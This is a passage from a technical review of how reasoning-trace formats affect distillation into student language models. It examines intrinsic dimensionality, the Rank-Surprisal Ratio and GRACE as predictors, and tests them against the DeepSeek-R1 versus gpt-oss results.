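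Fan and colleagues also found that the student scored higher when fine-tuned on all 1,000 of its own traces (43.3%) than on only the 421 with right answers (33.3%). The two sets differ in size as well as correctness. Filtering also removed many of the longest traces, which probably belonged to the hardest problems.

*Weasel* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that carry out tasks on websites, where training a reasoning model on another model's traces could leave it performing worse than before. Its method therefore keeps the expert's action at each step, but shows that action to the student and has the student write its own reasoning for it. This keeps the style familiar to the student, but carries the same risk as maths traces written towards a known answer.

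## Measures that try to predict which format will teach best

Familiar wording helps a student, but not if the reasoning is wrong throughout or irrelevant to the question. Several research groups have tried to combine these properties into a single number that predicts how well a student will do. If such a number predicted well, it could replace a lot of trial and error, and it would also be evidence for the explanation it is based on.

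*Beyond the Answer* defines what such a number should predict. Train one copy of the student on a set of traces and another on the same examples with the traces removed, with all other settings the same. The teaching utility of the traces is then

$$U = M(\text{trained with traces}) - M(\text{trained on answers only})$$

where M is the score on a particular test. Utility can differ from test to test. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, executed programs have a higher utility than free prose on problems with large numbers and a lower one on problems with irrelevant sentences. A measure that depends only on the student and the training data gives each format one number, so it can't predict both results.

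### Rules that take less information to state

The minimum description length principle holds that, of two rules that fit the same data, the one that takes less information to state should generalise better. Suppose a student has to reproduce the answers to 1,000 sums. It could store the answers in a table, which grows with every new sum and doesn't help with sums that aren't in it. Or it could store the procedure for adding digits and carrying, which stays the same length and works for all of them.

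A pre-trained model already contains a great deal of information, so what matters in fine-tuning is how much has to change. Intrinsic dimensionality measures this by counting parameters. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained model's parameters, and let training adjust only d numbers, $\theta_d$, which a fixed rule P turns into changes to the full model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

If A(d) is the accuracy that the student reaches with d trainable numbers and τ is a chosen threshold, the intrinsic dimensionality is

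$$d_{\mathrm{int}} = \min\{d : A(d) \ge \tau\}$$

Earlier researchers used this quantity to compare different models on the same data. Prasad and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the format of the traces. They predicted that the student would need fewer parameters to learn good traces, even long ones, because each step from question to answer would be simpler.

### Adapters of different sizes

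To limit the number of trainable parameters, they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Training adjusts only B and A. The number r is the adapter's rank. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 1 has only 4,000 and one of rank 10 has 40,000. For L matrices of width $d_{\mathrm{model}}$, the total is

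$$d = 2 \cdot L \cdot d_{\mathrm{model}} \cdot r$$

The smallest adapter in the experiment had rank 1 and changed only two kinds of matrix, while the largest had full rank and changed all the matrices in every layer. At full rank, B and A together contain twice as many numbers as a square W₀. This is why the largest adapter for the 4-billion-parameter student had 5.2 billion trainable parameters.

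Prasad and colleagues chose 30 adapter sizes for the larger student and 20 for the smaller one, each a constant multiple of the one before. They trained each student on every format at each of its adapter sizes, then measured its accuracy on the training questions.

Prasad and colleagues used one accuracy threshold for all formats. To set it, they trained the student at full capacity for one pass through each format's data and took 90% of the highest training accuracy that any format reached. This came to 63.0% for the larger student and 24.3% for the smaller one. They stopped after one pass because later accuracy increasingly reflects memorised answers. Earlier studies had used a percentage of the best accuracy that full fine-tuning reached on the same data. Here, that would have given bare answers a very low threshold, because they never lead to high accuracy.

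In one reading, the larger student first reaches 63% accuracy with an adapter of 1.49 million parameters when it is fine-tuned on executed programs. It needs 2.05 million with free prose, 3.92 million with short prose, and 533 million with a single equation. Accuracy is the geometric mean of the six word-problem tests. The table gives all fourteen readings in millions of parameters.

| Format | 4B: accuracy | 4B: parameters | 1B: accuracy | 1B: parameters |
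|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Executed program | 46.2% | 1.49 | 11.8% | 1.03 |
| Repeated checking | 43.8% | 2.05 | 10.6% | 7.34 |
| Free prose | 42.0% | 2.05 | 8.3% | 7.34 |
| Gemini prose | 39.4% | 2.55 | 9.7% | 31.45 |
| Simulated program | 38.9% | 1.49 | 9.0% | 7.34 |
| Plan and solve | 38.2% | 2.05 | 11.2% | 7.34 |
| Critical thinking | 37.5% | 104 | 9.1% | 31.45 |
| Short prose | 32.6% | 3.92 | 8.7% | 1.03 |
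| Short prose, 2 distractors | 26.3% | 533 | 5.4% | 7.34 |
| One equation | 22.1% | 533 | 4.4% | 31.45 |
| Short prose, 4 distractors | 21.4% | 2,730 | 2.9% | 31.45 |
| Short prose, 8 distractors | 11.7% | 1,969 | 1.6% | 135 |
| Filler text | 8.2% | 2,730 | 2.4% | 83 |
| Bare answer | 7.2% | 5,246 | 1.8% | 119 |

These numbers are useful only for comparing formats, because even the smallest are far too large for the counting formula from learning theory to guarantee anything with so few training examples.

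### How well each measure ranks the formats

Prasad and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the student's accuracy. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the formats in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the order. A positive value means that accuracy tends to be higher when traces are longer or, for measures other than length, when the measure is lower.

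| Measure | 4-billion-parameter student | 1-billion-parameter student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intrinsic dimensionality | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Token perplexity | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Length | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Sequence likelihood | −0.17 | −0.18 |

(Recalculating the 0.75 from the published readings gives 0.72.)

Trace length predicts poorly which format will teach best, because accuracy doesn't keep rising as traces get longer. The larger student's three best formats average between 189 and 547 tokens, and the longest format, with eight distractors, is among the worst.

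Sequence likelihood also fails because of length. A trace's negative log-likelihood is its number of tokens multiplied by the logarithm of its perplexity. The number of tokens varies 94-fold between formats and the log perplexity only about 9-fold, so ranking formats by this measure mostly ranks them by shortness and puts bare answers first. Prasad and colleagues point out that the measure works well for comparing different models on the same text, where length cancels out.

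The measure that failed here is a description length, which is the information needed to write out the training data using the student's predictions. But it uses the student's predictions from before fine-tuning, so it counts the filler format's stock sentence again in every example. Adding up the loss on each new example as training proceeds would be a fairer test of the description length principle, since the stock sentence would then add to the total only while the student was learning it.

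Token perplexity avoids the problem by dividing by length, but it can't detect irrelevant text. Short prose with eight distractors has a lower perplexity than critical thinking, but fine-tuning on it gives less than a third of the accuracy.

### Does intrinsic dimensionality predict accuracy or restate it?

The measure is calculated from the student's accuracy on the training questions and predicts the same student's accuracy on similar questions. A format that works well at full capacity will usually work fairly well with a smaller adapter too, so some of the correlation probably arises because both quantities measure accuracy. Token perplexity lacks this advantage because calculating it requires no training.

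Prasad and colleagues used training accuracy at full capacity after one pass to set the threshold, but did not include it among the measures they compared. If this accuracy ranked the formats as well as intrinsic dimensionality does, testing many adapter sizes would add nothing to the prediction.

The measure is more than a restatement. A student can reach high training accuracy by memorising, and memorising takes parameters. With single equations and 533 million parameters, the larger student gets 63% of its training questions right, but even at full capacity it solves only 44.6% of new ones. Many of those parameters probably store answers to particular questions, like the table of sums, which would explain the high count and fit the description length principle.

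The high correlations also depend heavily on formats that few people would choose: bare answers, filler, single equations and the three with distractors. Among the other eight, the rank correlation for intrinsic dimensionality, calculated from the published figures, is 0.66 for the larger student and 0.08 for the smaller one. For token perplexity, it is 0.40 and 0.05. None of these values is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.74 with eight formats. Intrinsic dimensionality separates good formats from bad ones, but there is little evidence that it can be used to rank the good ones.

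Ties are part of the reason. For the smaller student, eleven of the fourteen formats share three values. Five formats tie at 7.34 million parameters, including plan and solve, which reaches 11.2% accuracy, and short prose with two distractors, which reaches 5.4%. For the larger student, executed and simulated programs tie at 1.49 million, although executed programs score 7 points higher. The readings are also coarse. In the larger student's sweep, each adapter is about 1.4 times the size of the one before, and executed programs and free prose are only one step apart. Another random seed could easily move a format by that much.

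The lead over token perplexity is uncertain even with all fourteen formats, because a correlation of 0.82 at that sample size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.94, which includes 0.93.

### What the robustness checks cover

Prasad and colleagues repeated the calculation with the threshold at 70% and 80% of the highest first-pass accuracy, and again with a threshold based on validation accuracy. The correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 for the larger student and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the smaller one, so the result evidently didn't come from a lucky choice of threshold. But every version still depends on the student's accuracy, so this check doesn't address the circularity.

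They also measured the mixed training sets in which half the traces led to wrong answers. The larger student's intrinsic dimensionality rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million with short prose, and from 2.05 million to 257 million with free prose. The measure therefore responds to correctness as well as style. But accuracy also fell, so this check can't separate the two either.

The researchers also tested LongPPL, a version of perplexity that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. Its correlation for the larger student was only 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the setting, so weighting tokens this way doesn't make perplexity a good predictor. To rule out undertraining, the researchers extended preliminary runs to 15,000 steps and found that accuracy had levelled off well before the 6,000 or 8,000 steps they used. They based these settings on runs at full capacity, though, and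 a small adapter may need a different learning rate to perform best.

On both the algorithmic and the cognitive puzzles, intrinsic dimensionality put the four formats in exactly the right order. On the cognitive puzzles, bare answers worked best and needed the fewest parameters (0.40 million, compared with 3.92 million for free prose), so a measure that simply favoured written-out reasoning would have failed. Token perplexity put the same four formats in exactly the wrong order. Four formats can come in 24 orders, so random rankings would have a 1 in 576 chance of being right for both groups. But these are only eight data points, and the measure again used the student's accuracy on the training puzzles.

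All these results come from two students in one model family. The smaller student's threshold is much lower than the larger one's, so we can learn little about how model size affects learning by comparing them.

The measure is impractical for choosing a format. Testing 14 formats at 30 adapter sizes requires up to 420 training runs for the larger student, while training on each format once and comparing the results takes 14. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge how much training this requires and suggest looking for a measure that needs less compute. They also note that LoRA gives only an upper limit on the true intrinsic dimensionality, since another way of restricting the parameters might need fewer.

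### Rank and surprisal

A cheaper approach starts from the student's predictions before training. Yang, Lai and colleagues argue that good traces should be unfamiliar enough to teach something but familiar enough to follow. Their measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, combines two numbers for each token. Surprisal is another name for the token's loss. Rank is the token's position when the student sorts its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, so the most probable token has rank 1. For a trace of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, the ratio is

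$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{Rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

Lower is better. The best tokens are ones the student considers improbable but still places near the top of its list.

The table compares three four-token passages. The first two are invented. The third, "Check no extra trick", comes from a trace by gpt-oss-20b and uses the values that the researchers measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

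| Passage | Ranks | Total surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Each token has probability 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 9.5 |
| Each token has probability 0.2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.44 | 1.2 |
| "Check no extra trick" | 153, 504, 18, 1,414 | 32.50 | 9.8 |

The first passage gets a poor score because the student would have written it anyway, and the third because three of its tokens are far down the student's list. The formula counts each of those three as 100. Real traces mix all kinds of tokens, so their scores differ much less. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the eleven teachers' scores range from 2.78 to 3.83.

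Yang and colleagues tested the ratio on their eleven teachers and five students, with 5,000 problems per teacher. Its rank correlation with the students' accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across students and averaged 0.86. The correlation was 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.53 for trace length and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy. The second-best measure, at 0.65, does not depend on the student. It scores a trace by its length and by how often it uses words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

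Unlike intrinsic dimensionality, the ratio does not use the trained student's accuracy, so it avoids that circularity. It is also quick to compute, taking about an hour on one graphics processor for 5,000 long traces.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the result depends heavily on limiting rank to 100. With a limit of 50 or no limit, the average correlation drops to 0.70. The researchers tried several limits on the same eleven teachers and reported the best result, so the correlation may be lower for new teachers. Second, the match between trace and student may matter less than the theory suggests. When the researchers calculated every score with Qwen3-14B instead of the actual student, the correlation was still 0.79. Much of the ratio's success must therefore come from qualities that make a teacher good for all five students.

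They also used the ratio to build new training sets, which is a stronger test than a correlation. For each problem, they picked the trace with the lowest ratio out of 33. The students' average score on four maths tests was 51.3%, compared with 44.0% for random picks and 45.1% for the traces with the lowest surprisal. On graduate-level science questions, the average rose from 35.3% with random picks to 40.4%. But between 45% and 77% of the selected traces came from one teacher, QwQ-32B, and students trained on that teacher alone averaged 50.1% in maths. Most of the gain in maths could therefore come from finding a good teacher rather than choosing the best trace for each problem.

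### Do different examples push the student the same way?

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead of probabilities. An example's gradient shows how the student's parameters would have to change to make that example more probable. The paper's score, GRACE, is low if the gradients are small and point in directions that many examples share. Small gradients suggest that the traces are close to what the student can already do. Shared directions suggest that what the student learns from one example will help with others.

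To calculate the score, they take four responses from a teacher to each of 512 problems, compute the student's gradient for each response, and compress each gradient to 512 numbers. They split the problems into ten parts and compare each part with the other nine:

$$\mathrm{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mathrm{Tr}\left(\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\right)$$

Here C is 10, $\Sigma_i$ describes the size and direction of the gradients in part i, and $\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}$ describes the directions of the gradients in the other parts. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Inverting $\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}$ gives more weight to directions that are rare in the other parts. Suppose 90% of the other gradients' spread lies in one direction and 10% in another. A gradient of length 1 then adds about 1.1 to the score if it points in the common direction and 10 if it points in the rare one.

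The tests of GRACE on GSM8K used fifteen teachers, each sampled at eight levels of randomness. For a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, GRACE's rank correlation with accuracy after training was 0.86, compared with 0.44 for the student's loss before training and 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy. The teacher with the best GRACE score produced a student within 0.3 points of the best one. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, produced a student 7.7 points below the best one. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo student, GRACE's correlation was 0.74. GRACE also predicted the Llama student's accuracy well on GSM-Symbolic, the set with new names and numbers.

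All these teachers wrote short traces. GRACE had an average correlation of only 0.59 on the long traces of Yang and colleagues. Repetition may be one reason. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that repeated text becomes easy to predict, which shrinks the gradients and improves the score even if the student learns nothing from it. They consider this rare among good teachers, but long traces often restate earlier results.

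### The two teachers as a test

The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b is a hard case for these measures. When trained on about 500,000 problems, students of R1 fitted their teacher's traces more closely than students of gpt-oss did, but solved fewer test problems. Li, Xi and colleagues write that data diversity and alignment between teacher and student, the properties behind GRACE and the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, do not explain this result.

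The scores Yang and colleagues published show the conflict clearly, because two of their students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, appear in both studies. In the first four rows of the table, lower is supposed to be better. The last two rows give the students' average accuracy in each study and can't be compared with each other, because the studies used different tests.

| | Llama, R1 | Llama, gpt-oss | Qwen, R1 | Qwen, gpt-oss |
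|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surprisal per token | 0.95 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| Gradient size | 52.8 | 120.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| GRACE | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 3.00 | 3.97 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| Accuracy, 5,000 problems | 28.1% | 15.2% | 47.3% | 40.7% |
| Accuracy, 500,000 problems | 29.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

All four measures give R1 the better score for both students. This matches the result of the experiment with 5,000 problems but not the one with 500,000. The scores come from the traces in the smaller experiment, so they would differ somewhat for the larger one. But in the larger experiment, too, the gpt-oss traces were harder to fit, with higher training loss throughout.

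The larger experiment therefore contradicts the predictions of token perplexity (another form of surprisal), gradient size, GRACE and the Rank-Surprisal Ratio. It also contradicts the idea that longer traces are better, since R1's are much longer. The word-counting score, which rises with words such as "perhaps" and "might", is also wrong, since it rates R1 far above gpt-oss. Li, Xi and colleagues improved their students by removing the R1 traces with the most words of this kind. Sequence likelihood would have picked gpt-oss, but only because its traces are short, and it would have been wrong about the smaller experiment.

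One possible reason is that all four measures in the table describe the student before training, and the student may learn an unfamiliar style if the training set is large. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of data can matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5% when they trained it on one set of 55,000 traces from all eleven teachers, compared with 28.5% on the 5,000 traces with the lowest ratios. Qwen3-14B's score instead fell from 78.6% with the selected traces to 72.7% with all of them. A better measure might have to account for the size of the training set.

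Newer methods are designed to separate the kinds of familiarity that a single loss mixes. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that picking reasoning steps with low student loss discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem. It therefore ranks teachers by the student's loss on each teacher's rephrasing of the question, before any reasoning. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) combines a trace's quality, its difficulty for the student, and the student's ability to understand it.

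Nobody has yet measured intrinsic dimensionality on the traces of R1 and gpt-oss. It could succeed where the other measures fail, because it depends on how many answers the student gets right rather than how well it predicts the text. A student might need few parameters to imitate R1's style but many more to reach correct answers that way. Researchers could test this by training adapters of increasing size on both teachers' traces for the same problems, once with 5,000 problems and once with a much larger set. If intrinsic dimensionality explains which traces teach best, R1's traces should need the smaller adapter with 5,000 problems, and gpt-oss's traces should need the smaller one with the larger set.
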